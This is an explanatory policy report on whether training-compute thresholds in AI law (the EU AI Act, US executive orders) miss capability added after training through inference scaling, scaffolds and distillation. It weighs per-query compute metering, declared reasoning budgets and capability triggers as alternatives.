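# Metering Inference Compute and Capability Triggers as Alternatives to Training-Compute Thresholds

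## What do training-compute thresholds measure, and what happens after training?

A training-compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Developers of models above the cutoff have extra duties, such as testing the models for dangerous abilities or telling a government about them. The European Union has applied such a threshold since August 2025. The United States set one in an executive order in October 2023, but a new president revoked the order in January 2025.

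The compute count stops when training ends, but the model can still improve. Its owner can let it reason for longer before it answers, run it a thousand times on one problem and keep the best attempt, give it a web browser and a place to run code, or tune it a little further. None of this requires a training run above the legal threshold. A model that fell well below the threshold may therefore gain abilities that lawmakers hoped the threshold would flag.

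### Operations, tokens and weights

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. It reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. To produce one token, a computer multiplies the numbers representing the text so far by the weights and adds up the results, layer after layer. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

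FLOP measures an amount of computation, whereas chip makers quote a speed, FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the amount to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an NVIDIA A100, a common chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. About 53,000 A100s would have to run at peak speed for a week to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

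Training sets a model's weights by running the model over an enormous amount of text, comparing its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Inference is running the model to get answers, with the weights held fixed. "Compute" is the computation that either one uses.

For a standard language model there is a handy estimate of training compute:

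C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from two passes through the network. In the forward pass, which makes the prediction, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of about 2N FLOP. The backward pass, which computes how to change each weight, takes about twice as many, or 4N. Inference uses only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token. Both figures are approximate and leave out computation that grows with the length of the text being processed. For a model that uses only some of its weights on each token, N should be the number in use.

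Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Running it takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, about one part in 45 billion of the training compute. If the model instead reasons for 100,000 tokens in each of 1,000 attempts at the same problem, inference compute rises 100,000-fold to 2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is still about 450,000 times less than training. Adding inference compute on a hard task to the training total would therefore hardly ever push a model over the threshold, however much the extra inference improved the answer.

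Across all users, however, the example model's inference compute equals its training compute after 45 trillion tokens, because training takes 6N FLOP per token and inference takes 2N. A service that handled a trillion tokens a day would reach that total in about six and a half weeks.

### Why legislators chose training compute

The main reason is that training compute correlates with capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Lower error tends to mean better performance on real tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these relationships is imprecise and call training compute a very crude proxy for risk.

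Training compute is also a practical measure. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and usually does, because large runs are expensive and need planning. The expense also matters to legislators because it keeps small firms and universities out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate the hardware cost at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a low rental price for chips and counting only the final large run.

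Training compute is fairly easy to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding, let a developer use the 6ND formula or work from the hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one worked example, a model took 370,000 hours of chip time on NVIDIA H100s, which at half of peak speed comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. With either method, the estimate has to be accurate to within 30%. The compute behind the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, and at that pace 30% is less than three months' growth. The margin matters more to a developer close to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it runs from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which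 straddles the threshold.

### The European and American lines

The AI Act's *Article 51* covers "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It classifies such a model as having "systemic risk" if it has what the Act calls high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has those capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

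A provider can contest this presumption. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 51 also directs the Commission to amend the thresholds when technical change makes it necessary. European law therefore already lets regulators designate models based on capability, and with the compute threshold they don't have to assess the capabilities of every model.

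The American threshold was ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing large models. Until the Secretary settled on a better definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of safety tests.

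President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), his Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, instead uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model", and companies may decline the government review that follows. The 10^26 figure remains in state law, in California's SB 53.

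### Inference inside training

Some inference takes place before a model is finished and, unlike inference at deployment, counts toward the legal threshold. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference at deployment, which serves a user's request, from inference during training, in which a developer runs a model to produce training data for the next model.

The EU count includes inference during training. It covers computation on all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including the production of synthetic data. In the European Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100. Developers need not count safety testing, failed experiments that only taught their staff something, or the compute that trained a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller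 model learns to imitate (distillation). The count also excludes inference for users after release.

Heim and Koessler favored counting only pre-training, the first large run. They reasoned that later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and that including it would make developers measure again after every adjustment. The first reason is now weaker. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) as on pre-training for its Grok 4 model, in which case counting only pre-training would have missed about half of the total.

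Ord uses DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero to show how both kinds of inference can improve one system. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, running its neural network thousands of times, and so played much better than the network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had picked, and repeated the cycle with the stronger network. By the end, the network with search had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The same network without search rated 3,055. A count on the European model would include the compute used to reach 3,055 but not the compute behind the other 2,130 points, which come entirely from the search during play.

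Ord acknowledges that it is uncertain whether language models can improve in the same way. He also points out that the EU threshold requires oversight only once a developer puts the model on the EU market. A company could therefore improve a model this way for its own use without anyone outside knowing.

### What a rule could measure instead

Once a model is deployed, a regulator could measure the compute it uses per request, the total compute it uses across all requests, or what the system can do.

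Per-query compute is the inference compute used for one request. Aggregate inference compute is the total over a period for one customer, model or provider. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that a single request takes far less compute than training, but the total for a widely used system can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

Per-query compute, which is closer to how much work a system does on a problem, can change independently of aggregate compute, which is closer to how much of the system is running. Suppose a company with a fixed stock of chips starts using a hundred times as much inference compute on every task. By Ord's reckoning, the chips can then run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. A meter on the data centre would show the same total as before. If a chatbot's user base instead grows tenfold, it consumes about ten times the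 compute without becoming more capable. Aggregate compute can still matter for safety, because many copies working in parallel could speed up a cyberattack or a disinformation campaign.

It also isn't always clear what counts as one query. A user can send the same prompt a thousand times and keep the best reply. This may look like a thousand ordinary requests in the provider's records, even though the user was making one compute-heavy attempt at a single task.

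The law's ultimate target is capability, which belongs to the whole system. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the weights and source code and "system" for everything beyond them, such as calls to other models. Developers call much of that surrounding software a scaffold. It gives the model tools, a memory and repeated attempts. The same weights can pass a test with a good scaffold and a large inference budget (the most tokens, time or money the system may use) and fail it without them. In some cases these additions improve capability as much as a training run several times larger would. Any test result therefore depends partly on elicitation, meaning how hard the testers tried to get the best out of the model.

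Legislators have four broad options. They could make developers count the compute their systems use on each query, and either disclose it or keep it under a cap. They could require compute providers, the companies that rent out computing hardware, to report customers who run inference on a large scale. They could adopt capability triggers, so that duties begin when a model reaches a stated level in tests, however much compute its training used. Or they could keep the training-compute threshold as an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and add one or more of the other measures to judge the models above the threshold and catch some of those below.

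## How much capability can be added to a model after training?

The gain from extra inference or better software varies widely by task and is largest where answers are easy to check.

### Better answers from the same weights

A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so it does little computation when it answers in one word. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it can read each step when producing the next, much as a person uses scratch paper. Developers of "reasoning models" train them to do this at length and to go back over their mistakes. Typically, each tenfold increase in tokens raises a test score by a similar number of percentage points, until scores level off.

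Repeated sampling is cruder. A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt gives different answers. If each attempt has probability p of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one right answer, and 500 attempts give 99.3%.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, it produced at least one working fix for 56%, when the best single-attempt result from any system was 43%. If the model had had the same 15.9% chance on every bug, it would have fixed 82% of them within ten attempts and practically all of them within 250. For many of the bugs, its chance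 per attempt must have been close to zero, so repeated attempts did little to help.

In search, software has the model propose several next steps, scores each partial solution, and uses further compute on the promising ones. AlphaGo Zero's look-ahead worked this way. For language tasks, a second model, called a verifier, often does the scoring. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) examined verifier-guided search and a method that adapts a model's answers to the prompt, and found that the value of each depended heavily on the question's difficulty. Matching the method to the question made the extra compute more than four times as efficient as sampling many answers and keeping the best. At equal FLOP, a small model with extra inference compute beat a model 14 times larger, but only on questions the small model already sometimes got right.

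Scaffolds can supply things that longer reasoning can't. A web search returns facts missing from the weights, a code interpreter does exact arithmetic, and a memory file stores a plan during a long task. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that some post-training enhancements improved models as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the training cost.

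### Why checking matters

If a model generates 500 answers and five are right, they are useful only to someone who can tell which five. A programmer can run each program against automatic tests, and a mathematician can run each proof through a proof checker. There is no such test for a business strategy, and reading all 500 may take longer than writing one.

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, kept improving with more samples when any correct program among them counted as a success. But when it had to filter its samples down to ten submissions, performance eventually stopped improving, because the filter didn't reliably keep the correct ones.

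In ordinary work, results are probably rarely easy to check. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) expected easy checking only where the goal is a concrete result in a formal system, and suggested hacking and chip design as possible examples with economic relevance. Hacking is an awkward exception for regulators. An attempted break-in either works or doesn't, and an attacker who can rehearse on a copy of the target can tolerate many failures.

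### Exchange rates between inference and training

Villalobos and Atkinson wanted to know how much training compute a developer could save by using more inference, with performance held constant. They fitted curves to results from board games, image models, programming and mathematics, and drew from them these rough expectations for models of GPT-4's generation:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Equivalent saving in training compute |
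|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, unless they need specific facts or very narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable subtasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap retries | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The bottom row is the most alarming, but it has the weakest support. It is based on programming data, and the fitted curve extends over twice the range of the data. Results from Minerva, a mathematics model, levelled off even when one correct sample was enough for a problem to count as solved. Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in the figure for that reason.

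The more modest figures have firmer support. In the AlphaCode case with ten submissions, extra inference could replace at most a tenfold increase in training compute, and this took about 28 times more inference. In the board game Hex, programs that played badly could manage with a tenth of the training if they used roughly 40 times more inference to search further ahead, but this trade disappeared as they approached perfect play. Combining methods can replace more training compute, though methods that work in the same way interfere with each other. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to reduce training compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at best, unless results were easy to check.

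A newer estimate is similar. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) collected public test results for many models and grouped them by estimated training compute in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million output tokens, while those trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, but those token counts differ by a factor of about 14.

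The ratio in FLOP may well be lower still, since a smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token. The models compared also differ in much besides training compute, and the comparison leaves out repeated sampling. Even so, the figure is useful because it comes from the era of reasoning models and roughly agrees with one from before it.

Scores in this data levelled off for models from every release period, although newer models could use more tokens before that happened. The exchange rate between training and inference compute also varied by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much training compute as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. With extra reasoning, the larger model's score rose about five times as fast as the smaller model's on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of tool use in customer service.

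### Could a 10^24 model match a 10^27 one?

Ord gives an example that worries people who defend training-compute thresholds. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, by using 10,000 times more inference compute.

Ord offers this as an illustration and has not tested it, but his figure of 10,000 is less extreme than it looks. At Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rates for a tenfold saving in training (14-fold more inference by the token counts, or 25-fold as stated), a thousandfold saving would take between about 3,000 and 16,000 times more inference.

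However, the rate has to hold across three successive tenfold increases, and most of the evidence suggests that the gains run out sooner. Ruiloba Portilla doubts the example because of these plateaus. Ord agrees that current methods often reach a ceiling that extra compute can't raise, and that raising it takes serious research and engineering. He adds that companies are doing this research. For example, OpenAI's o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. He also points out that highly trained models benefit from inference compute too, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute.

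The example still matters to a regulator, because a misuser may need only a few answers. If an ordinary reply costs one cent, 10,000 times the compute costs $100. No company could offer that to every chatbot user, but it's a small expense for someone with one important problem. Ord expects the threat to appear first as very large scale-ups on a handful of tasks. Villalobos and Atkinson predicted that developers would do something similar, tuning their public products to run cheaply and keeping more capable versions that use more compute for internal work or a few customers.

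### The same model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal and the rules by acting. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with a human baseline. Humans can solve all the games. A program called a harness passes each game state to the model and sends the model's move back to the game.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model did so badly at the ARC-AGI-3 games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them, which it calls compaction. The score on the public games rose from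 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own model, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, found a similar effect in its own tests that September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's results for a newer model on non-public games under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserved Astra's hidden reasoning and used compaction.

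| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

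The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from the same model on the same day, but at different effort settings. With both at maximum effort, the gap is still large, at 62.7% against 98.6%. The adapter combines keeping the reasoning with compaction, so these results can't separate their effects.

The results also don't show that more inference compute produced the gain. The better runs were cheaper at every effort level, and on games that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Within each harness, maximum effort also cost less than no reasoning, presumably because a model that works out the rules early wastes fewer moves. The most expensive setup was therefore not the most capable one.

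The figures are also easy to misuse when comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The gap between 99.9% and 7.8% therefore combines the effects of new weights and new software.

### Open mathematics under a fixed budget

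The second piece of 2026 evidence does vary the amount of compute, though not in a fully controlled way. FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify proofs. If inference scaling works best where answers are easy to check, it should work on these problems.

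Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an official run in which five models had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, which raised the number of problems it had solved to five and the total cost from roughly $20,000 to over $220,000.

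The later attempts varied the budget, the agent setup and the number of tries, so they don't isolate the effect of extra compute. The individual results suggest that the importance of these factors differed by problem. Astra solved one of the original two problems in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271, and the other in all four. It solved each of two additional problems in one attempt out of three, at costs of $363 and $617. On most of the remaining problems, 172 completed attempts produced no solution.

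A billing mistake allows a cleaner comparison. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged the model at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that attempts that reached the supposed $300 limit had really used $545 to $572. During that run Astra disproved a third problem for $405, which the official score leaves out. With the same software and one attempt per problem, Astra therefore solved two problems at $300 and three at a little under twice that. A difference of one problem is weak evidence, though, and the model was pacing itself by a misleading budget display.

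By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them by proofs among the more than 700 that OpenAI released that month. Those solutions came from outside Epoch AI's protocol, so they provide little evidence of how much a larger budget would have helped Astra.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the role of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is the standard example of a model below the threshold that performs like a leading one. *The Inference Gap*, a conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, puts R1's training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and says the model matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The poster presents R1 as a case of extended inference making up for limited training.

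R1 shows that a model can fall below the threshold and still compete with a leading system of its day. But it is weak evidence about inference alone, because DeepSeek also changed the weights, using reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length. R1's scores reflect both that training and the long answers. A clean test would fix one set of weights and vary only the inference budget.

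Researchers can separate the gains from reinforcement learning from the gains from longer answers if they have both a reasoning model and the model it started from. Ord tried this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, and the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it used, drew a trend line, and measured how far the base model fell below that line at its own token count. He attributed that gap to reinforcement learning and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

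On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points to the score, and generating answers up to 30 times as long added 28. The extra inference compute therefore accounted for 82% of the gain, compared with 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

The 82% comes from one pair of models, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed that one was developed from the other. It is also hard to divide the credit between reinforcement learning and longer answers, because Ord says that reinforcement learning taught the model to use long answers productively. Without that training, the extra tokens might have achieved much less, so the 82% doesn't show how much an ordinary model would gain from more time.

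### How long do the costs last?

If Ord is right about where the gains come from, they add to the cost of every use. A developer pays for training once, but an answer 30 times as long costs about 30 times as much each time. Capabilities that depend on long answers would then be too expensive for most users, which would limit how widely anyone could misuse them.

In its February 2026 newsletter *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI calls Ord's framing useful but disputes that the burden persists, arguing that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Ruiloba Portilla's figures support the first point. The cost of reaching a fixed score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of standard tests, fell at a median rate of 73-fold a year, or 27-fold in a different calculation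 that excluded one outlying series. At those rates, a capability that costs $100 per answer today would cost between about $1.40 and $3.70 in a year.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared AI costs with human wages on the longest tasks that successive leading models could complete half the time. It found that the cost of the AI relative to a person doing the same work had not risen. Capping AI spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in task length. Ord had found moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially.

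Part of the disagreement may come from conflating two reasons for using more compute, as the title of a forum post, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, suggests. A model that completes a week-long job will use more tokens than one that completes an hour-long job, just as a person would need more hours, so total compute per task can rise even if the model uses no more compute on each part. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord said in February 2026 that his reservations about inference scaling concerned exploding costs, and that greater spending might well keep increasing the length of tasks that models can do.

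For thresholds, the falling price of reaching a given score matters more than who is right about the frontier, because a capability that only a well-funded laboratory can afford one year could be within a hobbyist's budget the next. Ord's percentages compare two models at one moment, whereas the price trend follows the cheapest model that reaches the score, which is often a newer one with better weights. Someone who keeps using an old model therefore won't get the full benefit of falling prices, but someone who switches to new models below the threshold might.

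### Moving the gain into the weights

Distillation can remove much of the compute needed for each answer. A developer runs a model with a large amount of inference compute, collects its best answers, and trains another model to produce similar answers directly. The second model can be smaller than the first or a further-trained copy of it. Ord expects the method to work particularly well in mathematics and programming, where the developer can check the answers before training on them.

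The one-off compute can be small compared with a legal threshold. If the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each at a million problems, it generates 10^12 tokens. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, this takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training on one good answer per problem adds another 6 × 10^21. The EU counts both, and if the developer uses them to improve the same model, the total comes to about 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still under the EU threshold.

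The distilled model may not match the best of 100 attempts, but it can use whatever it has learned with no more compute than an ordinary answer takes. Its users would send short requests and get short replies, so a meter on inference would register nothing unusual. Caparelli Piochi therefore treats distillation as a separate problem that declaring inference budgets would not solve.

A smaller model can also learn from a much larger one, whose training compute doesn't count toward the smaller model's total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that distillation and related ways of reusing models can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. It argues that regulators should account for that saving, and for heavy inference, when applying thresholds. At a tenfold saving, a model trained with just over 10^24 FLOP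 could perform like one above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Repeating the cycle, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, might improve a language model much further. Ord cites reports that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3, which would be one round of the cycle. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for further rounds are in place, since inference is getting cheaper and developers are building smaller models that cost less to run, but the public data can't show whether any laboratory has repeated the cycle.

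## Could the law count, disclose or cap the compute used on each query?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU's training-compute threshold, the revoked American one and the UK's voluntary code of practice, and found that none of them imposes obligations tied to inference. Lawmakers could change this by counting inference toward the training total, requiring companies to disclose how much compute a system may use on one request, or capping that amount. Measuring a request is fairly easy, since providers already bill for it. Interpreting the measurement is much harder, because capability depends on how a user combines requests that the provider sees separately.

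### Converting inference into training compute

Adding a query's compute to the model's training compute would achieve nothing, because even a very heavy query uses a tiny fraction of the compute that went into training. Pistillo and Villalobos instead propose that a regulator estimate how much extra training would have improved the model as much as the extra inference did, and then treat the model as if it had received that training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also calls it prudent to include inference in any measure of performance.

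The conversion starts from a baseline where the developer gets the best model for a given amount of training compute by increasing parameters and training tokens in proportion. Doubling both quadruples the training compute but only doubles the compute needed to generate a token. Inference compute at this baseline, which Pistillo and Villalobos call "compute-optimal", is therefore proportional to the square root of training compute. They put it at around 10^11 FLOP per request for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

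The regulator then measures how far actual use exceeds the baseline, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and converts the excess into a training-compute credit using Villalobos and Atkinson's exchange rates. For most tasks, two to three orders of magnitude of extra inference compute count as about two of extra training compute, while for mathematics and programming, five to six count as three to four.

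In the worked example, a developer uses 10^15 FLOP per request on the model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos treat this as 1,000 times the baseline, and as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute. That brings the adjusted total to 10^26 FLOP, above the EU threshold of 10^25. They call the example illustrative because the exchange rate between inference and training compute varies by task.

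The step from 10^11 to 10^15 is actually four orders of magnitude. This looks like a slip, since an earlier example in the same paper goes from 10^11 to 10^14 and correctly calls that three. The conclusion survives, because the model needs only one order of magnitude of credit to reach the EU threshold. A rule of thumb from Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a similar answer:

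effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

With four orders of magnitude of extra inference, the model comes out at 10^26.8. Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas.

### The cost of one token

A more serious problem is that the baseline of 10^11 FLOP "per request" is roughly what a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses to generate a single token, and hardly any useful request can be answered in one token. At the common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, such a model has about 91 billion parameters. By the 2N formula, it uses about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP to generate each token.

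Applied literally, the rule would catch almost everything. A 1,000-token answer (about 750 words) takes 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP, more than three orders of magnitude above the baseline. For that increase, the rule would add two orders of magnitude to the model's counted compute, raising it from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. If the same ratio holds for smaller increases, a one-sentence reply would be enough to raise it to 10^25 FLOP.

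Much smaller models would qualify too. The European Commission generally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose once its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. If producing a 1,000-token answer counted as a hundredfold increase in training compute, even a model at that level would reach 10^25 FLOP. Nearly every general-purpose language model would then fall into the AI Act's category for the most advanced models.

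Pistillo and Villalobos presumably meant to compare heavy use with an ordinary request, but the 10^15 FLOP in their example is enough for only about 5,500 tokens. A reasoning model can easily use that many on one hard question.

A regulator could repair the rule by setting the baseline at the length of an ordinary answer, but the result would depend largely on the length chosen. At Ord's rate, offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 27 times more inference. The model trained with 10^24 FLOP would therefore reach the EU threshold at about 8,000 tokens per request if the baseline were 300 tokens, and at about 270,000 if it were 10,000. Reasoning models have made long answers more common, so a baseline that followed typical use would loosen the rule over time.

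### A threshold that depends on use

Pistillo and Villalobos have reservations about their own proposal. They suspect that developers may not find it worthwhile to avoid a threshold by relying on heavy inference, since it makes every interaction more expensive. But that expense won't deter someone with only a few valuable problems to solve.

Pistillo and Villalobos also expect enforcement to be difficult for mathematics and programming. If extra inference can replace three to four orders of magnitude of training, a model trained with 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP could reach the EU threshold. They count hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP and even more above 10^22, which would be hard to monitor.

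The rule would also cover very cheap models. At the earlier estimate of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000. A converted threshold would therefore no longer reliably exclude universities and small firms.

Ord's main objection is that a combined threshold would depend partly on how someone uses a model, whereas the existing thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models. A user can spend 1,000 times the normal compute on a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount on an easy question, so the same model would have two different totals.

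Counting inference toward a threshold makes a model's legal status hard to predict. A developer can calculate training compute before a run begins, but can't know before release how much inference every customer will use. One customer with an unusual setup could push the model over the threshold, and if the weights are public, the developer may never find out. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, treats inference by downstream users as outside the scope of thresholds aimed at developers, although it accepts that a combined measure of training and inference compute could be useful in some contexts. Ord also considers a lower training threshold for models that have learned to benefit from long inference, but he expects it to add complexity and leave fewer clear cutoffs.

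### Inference that already counts in the EU

The EU already counts inference that helps to make a model, but not the compute used to answer customers, because recital 111 of the AI Act limits the count to activities before deployment. The Commission's guidelines interpret that recital when they tell providers to include, in general, "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", though that phrase could seem to cover both kinds of compute if read alone.

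The rule requires developers to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but not public synthetic data, which may be indistinguishable from other online content. A developer could therefore lower its compute total by publishing the dataset, though competitors could then train on it too.

A company might also save the answers its model gave to paying users and later train a new version on them. On a literal reading, the compute used to generate those answers would count toward the new version's total, even though the company originally used it to serve customers.

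Erben and colleagues estimate that when AlphaGo Zero played against itself, its search used 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP for each move. Training the network on that move took only about 10^11 FLOP. Inference therefore made up more than 99% of the compute, and a rule that counted only the compute used to update the weights would have missed nearly all of it.

Erben and colleagues would include the AlphaGo Zero search, because the games it produced depended on the network's state at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different network. They would leave out general-purpose synthetic data, which a developer can store and reuse for other models. The Commission's rule on private data is therefore broader than theirs.

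One concern was that the compute behind a training example depends on how selective the developer is, since a developer may generate 10 answers or 100 to get one good one. The Commission avoids that problem by counting the compute for all the answers, good and bad. This is manageable because one company runs the whole process and can keep records. By contrast, inference after release involves thousands of customers and has no natural end.

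The guidelines still leave a gap because providers need not count the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as reward models that score another model's answers. A developer could use a lot of compute to train a reward model, then use it after release to pick the best of many answers from the main model. Neither the reward model's training nor the generation of those answers would count toward the main model's total.

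### Declaring a maximum budget

Disclosure does not require an exchange rate. Goemans (2026), in a preprint from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that rules aimed at models become less effective as more progress comes from "non-model gains", including extra compute at inference. A disclosure rule would at least put the inference settings on record.

Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the maximum reasoning budget that anyone can set for a single call, meaning one request from software to the model. A provider might declare, for example, that its model can reason for up to 100,000 tokens per call. He suggests putting the requirement in a technical annex to the EU's code of practice, which sets out measures that providers can adopt to comply with the AI Act. He points out that the proposal doesn't depend on a research breakthrough.

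To make the declaration checkable, he calls for audit-grade logs and signed specifications for the API (the interface through which software sends requests). The provider would state the limit in the specification, and an auditor could search the logs for calls that exceeded it. The signature commits the provider to a figure but doesn't prove that the figure is true, so the check depends on the logs, and an operator could defeat it by falsifying them.

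The auditor wouldn't need to read the model's reasoning. According to Ansari, OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning but still reports how many tokens that reasoning used.

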